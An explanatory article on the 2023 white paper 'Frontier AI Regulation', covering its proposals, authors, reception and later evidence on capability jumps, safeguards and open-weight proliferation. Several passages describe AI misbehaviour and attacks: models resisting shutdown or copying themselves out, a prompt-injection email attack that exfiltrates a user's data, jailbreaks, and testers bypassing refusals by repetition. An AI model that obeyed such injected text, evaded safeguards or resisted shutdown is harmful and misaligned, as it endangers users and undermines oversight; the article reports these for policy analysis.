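# "Frontier AI Regulation" (July 2023): the proposal, its authors and its reception

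## What was the July 2023 paper, and what debate did it enter?

*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, is a white paper on how governments should regulate the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its 24 authors, who worked at AI companies, universities, think tanks and a law firm, posted it on the research server arXiv on 6 July 2023 and last revised it on 7 November 2023. They used "frontier AI" to mean, roughly, models so capable that they might endanger public safety on a large scale. They did not think any model then in use had reached that point, and were proposing rules for the next generation.

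"Frontier AI Regulation" makes a three-part proposal. Governments should start a process for writing safety standards with developers, academics and civil society. Regulators should be able to see what developers are doing, through registration, reporting duties and legal protection for whistleblowers. The third part is a way to make developers follow the standards. The authors expected voluntary schemes to fall short, so they considered giving a supervisory authority the power to investigate and fine. They also considered requiring companies to get a government licence to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps even to train one. They did not urge licensing for the systems of 2023, where the burden could outweigh the risk. Their initial list of standards would have developers assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, base the release decision on the findings, and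 keep monitoring the model afterwards.

### Some basic concepts

A foundation model is a model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the standard example. Their training usually begins with predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The training software adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine what output follows from a given input. The trained model can answer questions, translate, summarise and write code. A system that only composes music is too narrow to count as a foundation model.

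Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of an amount probably larger than any model had used by mid-2023, and estimated that such a training run would cost around $100 million or more in computing alone. Compute appeals to policymakers because developers plan it in advance and can count it, which they can't do with a model's dangerousness. Running a finished model costs far less than training one, so many more people can afford to misuse a powerful model than to build one.

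A finished model can still change. In fine-tuning, someone trains an existing model a little further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, which alters its weights. A team that wants to detect propaganda, for instance, can fine-tune a general language model on a labelled collection of propaganda tactics. This can be cheap. In March 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA, a model from Meta, on sample answers from an OpenAI model, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. (The copy does not seem to have matched the original's abilities.)

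A developer's control over a model depends on how people get access to it. A company can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API). It can then filter requests and answers, check who its customers are, cut off abusers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. If it instead lets people download the weights, they can run and alter the model themselves, and the company cannot take it back. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Users of its early versions could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

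Developers do not always control whether a model's weights become public. Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week people had posted them on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues call any free release of a model "open-source", even if its licence restricts use. Many programmers reserve that term for software without such restrictions, and "open-weight" is more precise.

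*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes tests of a model's capabilities from tests of its alignment. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something harmful, such as finding and exploiting a security flaw in software. An alignment evaluation checks whether it is inclined to cause harm, for example by resisting shutdown. Developers need both because a model that isn't inclined to cause harm may still have skills that a criminal could use.

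### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Signatories of an open letter responded by calling for a six-month pause so that society could consider the risks (Fortune, 2023). Discussion in Washington soon turned to permanent rules. On 16 May a Senate subcommittee heard three witnesses: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for challenging the AI industry's claims.

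In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman suggests licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. When Senator John Kennedy pressed the witnesses for two or three specific reforms, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed independent audits and safety standards, with tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself out "into the wild".

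The white paper, published seven weeks later, contains versions of all these ideas. It cites the hearing in a footnote, and several of its authors worked for OpenAI, so the similarity is unsurprising and is only weak evidence about who persuaded whom.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should fall. Altman replied that training compute would be the easiest test, with a threshold that would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a test of capabilities, which he thought harder to write but more accurate, and suggested two candidates: the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. He did not want to stop start-ups, independent researchers or open-source projects from working on less capable models.

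Senator Richard Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Marcus and Senator Josh Hawley were warier. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which rules change little but are so burdensome that only the big firms can comply. Hawley thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they are supposed to watch, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. In *AI #12* (May 2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted angry posts during the hearing from people who saw the call for regulation as a bid for commercial advantage, but he doubted that this was the main motive.

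The European Union was already drafting the AI Act. Early versions centred on a list of "high-risk" applications, but in May 2023 a committee of the European Parliament approved amendments that also covered foundation models. Mowshowitz reproduced a summary by a hostile critic, who reported that developers would have to register such models with the government and disclose their data sources, computing resources, test scores and adversarial testing. The critic concluded that the rules would in effect ban API access, though this was an opponent's reading of a draft. If the critic described the registration duty correctly, it was a notable step because it would apply to the model itself, regardless of its use.

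The British government, by contrast, proposed in a white paper of 29 March 2023 to regulate AI sector by sector, under five general principles, with a central function to coordinate and monitor. It reasoned that the risks of AI "depend principally on the context of its application". The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) collected reactions from researchers there. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, thought the sector-by-sector approach sensible for most AI, but he worried more about foundation models, since their broad abilities would affect many sectors at once. He was pleased that the government was considering whether to monitor the compute used in training runs and to require reports on frontier models above a certain size.

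### Regulating use or regulating development

These proposals reflected a disagreement about whether the law should regulate what people do with AI or how companies build the most capable models.

Montgomery told the senators that AI is a tool and that Congress should govern its deployment in specific settings rather than "regulating the technology itself". The strictest rules would apply to the uses that put people at greatest risk. With software that screens job applicants, for example, the employer is easy to find, the likely harm is familiar, and a regulator who already knows employment law can demand an assessment of whether the software is biased. The same underlying model needs no such attention when someone uses it to write jokes. Montgomery considered the EU's draft consistent with this approach.

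Senator Mazie Hirono did not see how a law built around uses would distinguish between asking a system for a joke and asking the same system for material to support an election fraud. Shevlane and colleagues make the related point that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in a setting that looks harmless.

Anderljung and colleagues go further and want rules to apply from development onwards. Rules on use work best on users whom a regulator can identify and punish, such as companies in safety-critical industries. Regulators can't do this with criminals and hostile governments, and once those groups have a dangerous model, it is late to start regulating. A thief can also take a model before its developer releases it, when there is no public use to regulate.

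"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges a weakness in its own argument, which is that whether an output does harm can depend almost entirely on context the developer cannot see. The same skilful copywriting is useful in a company's internal communications and harmful in a disinformation campaign. Tests during development can reveal what a model is able to do, but not what its future users will want.

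a strong point in IBM's favour. The case for development rules rests on the extreme harms, where waiting for someone to misuse the model would cost too much.

It also depends on frontier models being expensive to train. If only a handful of companies can afford to train them, a regulator can monitor them all. In a plain-language summary also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, three of the paper's authors, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, expected frontier models to cost upwards of hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, so the rules would place little or no burden on anyone else. In the full paper, Anderljung and colleagues concede that this could change. If millions of people had the resources to build such models, it might be better for governments to focus more on regulating use and defending against dangerous uses.

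Few people held either position strictly. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked Montgomery whether companies should need a licence to produce these tools, she answered "some of them, potentially, yes". Anderljung and colleagues call sector rules valuable and want frontier rules to complement them.

### The work it built on

Markus Anderljung, the first-named author, had worked out part of the reasoning in March 2023 with Julian Hazell. They described misuse as a chain in which someone acquires the means to do harm and uses them, the harm reaches its victims, and society responds. Governments and companies can intervene at any link, for example by prosecuting a fraudster or slowing the spread of a fake image. Anderljung and Hazell asked when it makes sense to intervene at the start of the chain, by limiting what AI models can do or who may use them.

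The difficulty is that restrictions that hinder bad users also hinder good ones, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They conclude that restrictions on capabilities are warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene. Sometimes the best target is something other than the AI. Governments control chemical weapons mostly by restricting access to the chemicals, and much less by restricting information about which ones are toxic.

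Anderljung and Hazell dealt only with intentional misuse, and their examples include narrow systems that predict new toxins. The July 2023 paper also covers accidents and loss of human control, but it leaves narrow systems to other laws.

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues studied how to find dangerous capabilities in AI models, which has to be done before anyone can restrict them. Seven of the 21 authors also worked on the July paper. Shevlane and colleagues list nine kinds of dangerous capability, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. They are concerned with extreme harm, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As a rule of thumb, they would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause such harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned.

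They also describe how testing would fit into a developer's work. Before a large training run, the developer tests smaller or earlier models for warning signs and tries to forecast what the new model will be able to do. It repeats the tests at intervals during training, and delays or pauses the run if the results are bad enough. Outside researchers and auditors examine the model before release. Testing continues after release because users find abilities nobody anticipated and developers keep updating their models.

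Most of this was advice to companies, although Shevlane and colleagues thought that a regulator or outside auditor might one day have to approve a risky training run. Anderljung and colleagues built their standards on the same kind of testing and argued that governments should make sure developers carry it out. They admitted that no robust and comprehensive set of tests existed yet.

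## Who wrote it, and what did their names commit them to?

Eight of the 24 authors listed a company as an affiliation. Four worked at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind and one at Microsoft. The eighth, Sara Hooker, was at Cohere For AI, the research lab of the Canadian developer Cohere. A ninth author, Yonadav Shavit, listed only Harvard but, according to a note on the title page, did the work as an independent contractor for OpenAI.

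The other 15 came from think tanks, universities and the law firm Akin Gump. Several had more than one job, so this table lists each person in one group, with any other affiliations in brackets.

| Group | Authors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage, Gillian Hadfield (University of Toronto, Vector Institute) |
| Google DeepMind | Joslyn Barnhart, Lewis Ho |
| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz |
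| Cohere For AI | Sara Hooker |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Markus Anderljung (Center for a New American Security), Anton Korinek (Brookings Institution, University of Virginia), Jonas Schuett, Robert Trager (University of California, Los Angeles) |
| Other think tanks and non-profits | Tim Fist (Center for a New American Security), Jess Whittlestone (Centre for Long-Term Resilience), Duncan Cass-Beggs (Centre for International Governance Innovation), Ben Chang (Andrew W. Marshall Foundation), Divya Siddarth (Collective Intelligence Project) |
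| Universities | Shahar Avin (Cambridge), Justin Bullock (University of Washington; also Convergence Analysis, a think tank), Tantum Collins (Harvard), Noam Kolt (Toronto), Yonadav Shavit (Harvard; OpenAI contractor) |
| Akin Gump | Alan Hayes, Kevin Wolf |

No author lists Anthropic or Meta as an affiliation. Meta's absence probably matters more, because it had gone further than the other big American developers in sharing model weights, and the paper treats the free release of weights as one way for dangerous capabilities to spread. No author lists a civil-rights or consumer organisation either, although the authors wanted civil society to help write the standards.

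In their acknowledgements, Anderljung and colleagues thank 34 people for feedback and input, without giving their employers. The 34 include Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open-weight models. Being thanked does not imply agreement. The acknowledgements also list Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, who reviewed a draft and then published a long critique.

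### Who did the writing

Stars on the title page mark the six authors who did most of the work. Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe have one star, for a significant contribution that included writing, research, convening the group and setting the paper's direction. Barnhart, Korinek and Whittlestone have two stars, for editing, convening, detailed input and setting the direction. Anderljung and Korinek were the corresponding authors.

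Two of the three main writers worked for OpenAI, and three of the six lead authors worked for a company. Industry had a larger part in the paper than its share of the 24 names suggests.

The order of the names means little. The first six are supposed to be in alphabetical order (the final version puts Leung ahead of Korinek, presumably by mistake), and so are the other 18. Each of those 18 contributed "substantive ideas and/or work", which could mean writing, research, detailed feedback or taking part in a workshop on a draft. The authors don't record who did which, so a reader cannot tell whether Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, drafted a passage or commented on one.

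### What a signature meant

The title page also carries a disclaimer that, because the group was so large, authorship "does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper" and does not imply endorsement by anyone's employer. On a strict reading, then, being listed as an author commits a person to little more than having contributed.

OpenAI listed the paper on its research page. The Center for a New American Security, the Washington think tank where Anderljung and Fist had posts, put part of the paper's introduction on its website on the day of publication. Neither organisation endorsed the paper or committed itself to a policy by doing this, but readers who associated the paper with OpenAI had some reason to.

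The wording of the proposals is a better guide to what the group could agree on. "Frontier AI Regulation" says that government intervention "will be needed". It uses the verb "propose" for safety standards, but the weaker "consider" for a set of options that includes licensing. Someone who wanted regulators to know more about frontier models but disliked licensing could have signed it without contradicting themselves.

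The authors differed. Anderljung made clear within days that he wanted stronger measures than the paper recommends. Hooker later published a critique of compute thresholds, which the paper treats as a sensible first way to identify frontier models. Anyone who cites "24 experts" in support of licensing, or of a particular threshold, is claiming more than the authors agreed to. The list is better evidence that, by July 2023, people inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were willing to argue publicly that voluntary measures would probably not be enough.

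### The institute at the centre

GovAI has more authors on the list than any other think tank. It dates its founding to 2018, when Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, set it up inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to humanity's long-term survival. GovAI succeeded two smaller groups, one at Yale and one at Oxford.

In 2021 Dafoe had the opportunity to take a senior job at DeepMind. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his appointment there, so GovAI left and became a non-profit. The plan at the time was for Dafoe to stay on as co-leader. One reader of the announcement asked how an institute led by a DeepMind employee would study the regulation of AI companies. GovAI replied that it took such conflicts seriously and that people with a clear conflict over a candidate or a piece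 of research would not take part in decisions about them. Soon after the move, it also said that it did not accept money from private companies.

By the time of the paper, Ben Garfinkel was running GovAI. It was independent of Oxford but still a project of Effective Ventures, a charity linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks ways to do the most good with limited resources. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2023*, Garfinkel and his staff said they planned to leave Effective Ventures in 2024 and that Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, was their biggest funder to date. Dafoe and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, are among the people thanked in the paper.

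Several authors who worked elsewhere also had links to GovAI. Leung helped found and lead it at Oxford, as head of research and partnerships, before she became OpenAI's governance lead, according to GovAI's profile *Jade Leung*. Whittlestone, who led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is listed as an affiliate in GovAI's profile *Jess Whittlestone*. Including Anderljung and Korinek, four of the six lead authors had links to GovAI.

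The variety of employers on the title page therefore overstates how independent the lead authors were of one another. Some of them had been working on the same questions, in the same small field, for years. Agreement among the 24 authors therefore counts for less than agreement among 24 strangers would, though this is no argument against their conclusions. In 2023 it would have been hard to find many people who knew the subject and didn't know each other.

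### Why so many authors?

Soon after publication, two of the authors replied online to a reader who had complained that the proposals were weak. They explained their purpose, but neither was speaking for the group.

Justin Bullock conceded that the proposals were unambitious but said that ambition had not been the goal. The authors came from AI labs, other businesses, universities and non-profits, and common ground had been hard to find. They had wanted to see whether such a group could agree on useful next steps, particularly on what governments could do with existing tools. Bullock thought it significant that they had agreed.

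Bullock describes recommendations that the group agreed on, which is slightly at odds with the title-page disclaimer that every author is free to reject any of them. The most likely explanation is that people accepted the recommendations as a whole but still had doubts about parts of them.

Anderljung thought the paper was valuable mainly because people from many organisations had jointly argued that governments should regulate frontier models. He acknowledged that having many co-authors on a contentious subject often weakens the recommendations, but thought the tradeoff was worthwhile. He also worried that loud calls from industry for burdensome regulation can backfire, because people may suspect an ulterior motive.

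He went further than the paper and wanted "the more intense versions" of what it proposes. He expected that governments would need to require something like a licence or advance approval before companies deployed these models, and ideally before they trained particularly risky ones. Cloud companies might have to check that anyone buying more than a certain amount of compute either held the relevant licence or wasn't using the compute to train a model above a certain size. He was unsure about much of this, including whether to regulate at all while the practices the rules would require were still so undeveloped.

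The coalition was poorly suited to avoiding the look of an industry campaign, if that was its aim. OpenAI employed two of the three main writers, and its chief executive had asked the Senate for a licensing agency seven weeks earlier. Academic critics soon warned of regulatory capture. A paper written mainly by university researchers, with company staff only thanked at the end, would have been easier to defend. It might also have been a worse paper, since people inside the labs knew things about training and testing frontier models that outsiders could only guess at.

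### Where some of them went next

At least four of the authors later took on public roles, three of them in Britain.

When the investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the British government's new AI taskforce, its department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced in its first progress report, on 7 September, that Siddarth would join on secondment (a temporary loan from her employer) with Saffron Huang, her co-founder at the Collective Intelligence Project. They would help develop tests of frontier models' social effects. Hogarth argued in the report that a neutral third party had to develop such tests, or AI companies risked "marking their own homework".

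Leung followed in October 2023. She had worked at OpenAI since 2021, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). The taskforce announced her recruitment at the end of the month in Hogarth's *Second progress report* (2023). It soon became the AI Safety Institute, which changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

By May 2024 Leung was chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, as Hogarth reported in its *Fourth progress report* (2024). The institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested at least one frontier model before its release. Leung was therefore helping to build something close to the outside scrutiny that the July 2023 paper recommends, but without the enforcement she had also proposed. The testing rested on an agreement with the companies, and Hogarth noted that Britain had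 held off on new legislation because premature or excessively broad rules could damage innovation.

On 15 August 2025, the UK government announced in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) that she would advise the Prime Minister while keeping her job at the institute. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office said in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would become the institute's vice-chair, security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

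She was an obvious candidate even without the paper. She had helped to found GovAI and then led governance work at OpenAI, and the government was recruiting from a small field. Her career is therefore weak evidence of the paper's influence.

Avin, the Cambridge author, joined the same institute on secondment. In May 2024 CSER, his research centre, announced that he would lead a new grant programme at the institute with Christopher Summerfield, one of its research directors. The grants were for research on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks, a fairly different subject from regulating developers.

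Anderljung stayed at GovAI but took part in European rule-making. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the voluntary Code of Practice is meant to help them comply. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) lists him as a vice-chair of one of the four working groups that wrote it. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher whom the July 2023 paper thanks for feedback, was a vice-chair of another. The European Commission announced in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) that it had received the final version, developed by thirteen independent experts, on 10 July 2025. Of the posts these authors took, Anderljung's was the closest to the paper's subject, because it involved drafting the practices that frontier developers would be asked to follow.

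Chris Meserole, another of the people thanked in the paper, went to work for the industry. On 25 October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI named him the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, their joint body on the safe development of frontier models (OpenAI, *Frontier Model Forum updates*, 2023). Staff from three of those four companies had helped write the July paper.

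## Why did the authors think these models needed rules of their own?

Anderljung and colleagues base their case for regulation on three problems. The first, the Unexpected Capabilities Problem, is that a frontier model may have dangerous abilities that its developer neither expected nor found. The second, the Deployment Safety Problem, is that safeguards may fail to stop people from exploiting those abilities once the model is in use. The third, the Proliferation Problem, is that the abilities can spread quickly to criminals and hostile governments, whom a regulator cannot reach. The authors conclude that rules for particular sectors come too late, so regulation must cover a model's development, its general release and later changes that make it more capable.

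Each problem makes the others worse. Suppose a developer tests a new model for help with chemical weapons and finds little to worry about, but misses that the model is very good at breaking into computer networks. The developer trains the model to refuse questions about nerve agents and releases it with no safeguards against hacking. Some weeks later, users discover the skill. The developer can then add a filter or withdraw the model, but not if it has published the weights or someone has stolen them. The authors note that people may not learn how important it was to contain a model until after it has spread.

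Sector rules would do little to prevent criminal misuse. A hospital and a bank could follow every rule on medical and financial software when using a model, and a criminal gang could still use the same model to break into both.

### Can dangerous abilities appear without warning?

The overall performance of language models improves fairly smoothly as developers add compute, parameters and data. The usual measure is loss, roughly the model's error rate at its training task, such as predicting the next word. But it is hard to predict from loss which tasks a model will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues point to skills that seemed to appear suddenly, including unscrambling words, answering questions in Farsi and modular arithmetic (in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock).

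Jason Wei and colleagues had collected such cases in 2022 in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they call an ability emergent if models score no better than chance up to a certain scale and then do much better. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a large model could have them even when tests on small models found none.

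In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jumps may be an artifact of how researchers score the models. For example, if a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. A researcher who counts only fully correct answers would therefore see a sudden jump in the model's ability to add, while one who counts correct digits would see steady progress.

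*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the point more generally. A pass/fail benchmark measures only the probability that a model's underlying score exceeds the pass mark. That probability can rise sharply even while the distribution of the underlying score shifts smoothly as the model is scaled up.

In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues give two answers to Schaeffer's group. First, all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. People care whether a self-driving car crashes, and whether the answer to a sum is right. Second, a smooth measure helps a forecaster only if the forecaster knows in advance which one to use. A wrong answer could count as "less wrong" because it is numerically close or because the model made only one mistake in the working, and the two choices could lead to different forecasts.

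The authors concede here that underlying progress may be smooth, and make the weaker claim that nobody can yet predict when it will reach the level that matters. That is enough for the policy argument, which requires that developers be unable to forecast particular abilities reliably, not that those abilities appear suddenly. The authors also call for research into better measurement, which might reduce the problem.

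Researchers still disagree about emergence. According to the review *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues found that abilities appear once a model's loss falls to a certain threshold, and that this threshold remains even when performance is scored on a continuous scale. The review also reports that Lu and colleagues attribute the supposed new abilities to a mixture of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) found results consistent with abrupt transitions, but in too few models to be conclusive.

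Part of the trouble is that researchers use the word "emergent" differently. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), some use it for sudden jumps in test scores and others for any ability that a model's developers did not explicitly train for. An ability of the second kind could surprise a regulator even if it developed gradually.

A model can also become more capable after its developer has finished testing it. Users found that GPT-3-era models solved more problems when the prompt told them to think step by step. Fine-tuning and access to a calculator or search engine also help. Anderljung and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to test for every task a general-purpose model might do well. They say that releasing models in stages to small groups of users has been one of the main ways to discover what they can do. Some dangers may therefore be found only after release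 has begun.

The best later evidence on sudden gains comes from hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. In July 2026 its researchers wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had shown some of the largest jumps they had seen. Both jumps came in April 2026. In December 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

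These were large gains from one generation of models to the next, but they do not show that nobody could have forecast them. AISI's tests did detect them, and one of those tests is the kind of smooth measure that Schaeffer's group would favour. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network and counts the steps a model completes, so it records how far a model got even if it never finished. The researchers warn, though, that the count does not show whether a model got stuck because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long task.

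### Can safeguards hold once a model is in use?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Users get round this by "jailbreaking", or wording a request so that the model complies anyway. Outsiders can also attack a model through the material it reads. Anderljung and colleagues described an attack on an assistant that handles someone's email. The attacker sends a message that looks harmless to the owner but contains text that the model treats as an instruction to send the owner's private data elsewhere. The authors acknowledged progress against such attacks, but thought it unclear whether developers would ever be able to reliably prevent misuse in situations they had not foreseen.

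For open-weight models, the premise has held up well. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. Anyone with the weights can also often reverse the training that makes a model refuse.

Developers of closed models keep the controls that come with holding the weights. But the NCSC reported in November 2026 that some attackers were using "illegal API resellers", who resell access that buyers could not or would not get in their own names. This is evidence that criminals can get round checks on customers, though it doesn't show how well the best-guarded models resist them once they have access.

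### How quickly do capabilities spread?

Proliferation matters because a leading model is expensive to train but cheap to run. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues estimated that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create. They identified three ways capabilities could spread: the developer publishes the model, someone steals it, or someone else builds one that performs at least as well. They thought rivals commonly matched or beat a newly announced result within one to two years because many of the best models used simple methods and freely available data.

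They offered five examples. The last column of this table classifies them by how the capability spread.

| Original | What followed | Time | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, Nvidia's generator of realistic faces | Fake social media accounts with its pictures, discovered later in 2019 | Immediate | Nvidia released the model |
| LLaMA, Meta's language model | The same weights on several public websites | About 1 week | Leak |
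| ChatGPT | Alpaca, built at Stanford for under $600 | About 3 months | Imitation, using an OpenAI model's answers |
| GPT-3, OpenAI's language model | Gopher, a better-performing model from DeepMind | About 7 months | Independent work at a rival company |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures | OpenFold, similarly capable and free to use | About 2 years | Reproduction by a group of researchers |

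The authors caution that these cases are "not necessarily typical" and that some may be harmless or even beneficial. That caution is needed because the examples have little in common. Gopher reproduced GPT-3's abilities at another large company, which a regulator could easily have found. Alpaca was an imitation, probably a weaker one, and Stanford soon took it offline over its cost and safety, though the instructions for rebuilding it stayed on the web. Only StyleGAN and LLaMA are cases of a finished model passing straight to the public. None of the five was dangerous in the paper's sense. The table makes it plausible that capabilities spread, but it is weak evidence of how fast dangerous ones would spread.

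### How far behind are open-weight models now?

Much better evidence has since accumulated. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the best open-weight model with earlier models and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six on a stricter test that required the open model's estimated score to be higher. The average difference in scores between the best open-weight model and the best model overall was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

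The newest estimate is shorter. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), written by advocates of open models, gives a lag of about 4.4 months.

These figures probably understate how far behind open models are. Companies don't always release their best systems, so the true frontier may be further ahead. Open models also tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

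For public safety, how far open-weight models lag in dangerous skills matters more than how far they lag overall. In cyber, AISI found the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for a later model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. AISI warns that its measurements do not show whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026.

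Even the longest of these estimates is shorter than the one to two years that "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested. The paper was right that capabilities spread, but if anything it underestimated how fast. It is less clear whether the gap is closing, since AISI's measurements show it narrowing and Epoch AI's show it slightly wider than before October 2025.

Followers also seem to need less compute than leaders. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, though it labels the figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scored nearly the same on the index and by Epoch AI's estimate took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh as much. This supports the authors' worry about proliferation, but it weakens their remedy's assumption that highly capable models would remain so expensive that a regulator could keep track of everyone who built one.

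Running the models has become very cheap. At list prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the other two, and nobody was defending the simulated network.

### The distillation dispute

Alpaca was an early case of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors.

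In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice, Reuters reported in November 2026. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

The answer matters for the 2023 argument because a company can distil a model without its weights if it has enough of its outputs. If distillation is the main reason the gap is narrow, keeping weights secret protects less than it appears to, and governments would have reason to police access to closed models more strictly. If Chinese companies would have caught up anyway through their own research, stricter controls would delay them only a little. The official has an interest in the first explanation and the people close to the developers have an interest in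 the second, so neither side's account settles the question.

### What have attackers done with cheap models?

The NCSC offered some evidence on 24 November 2026 in a post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which Martin (2026) summarises in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Since September the agency had seen a marked rise in attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out an attack with little supervision. Their makers designed them to test an organisation's defences with its consent. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models" or the illegal resellers.

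This looks much like what the authors feared. Capable models had reached people beyond a regulator's control, and software added after release had made the models more useful for causing harm. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of the frameworks, Artex, which was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

But the agency also found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them. These crimes are serious, but much less severe than the global-scale harms that the paper uses to justify special rules.

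Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts them, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a break-in in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match.

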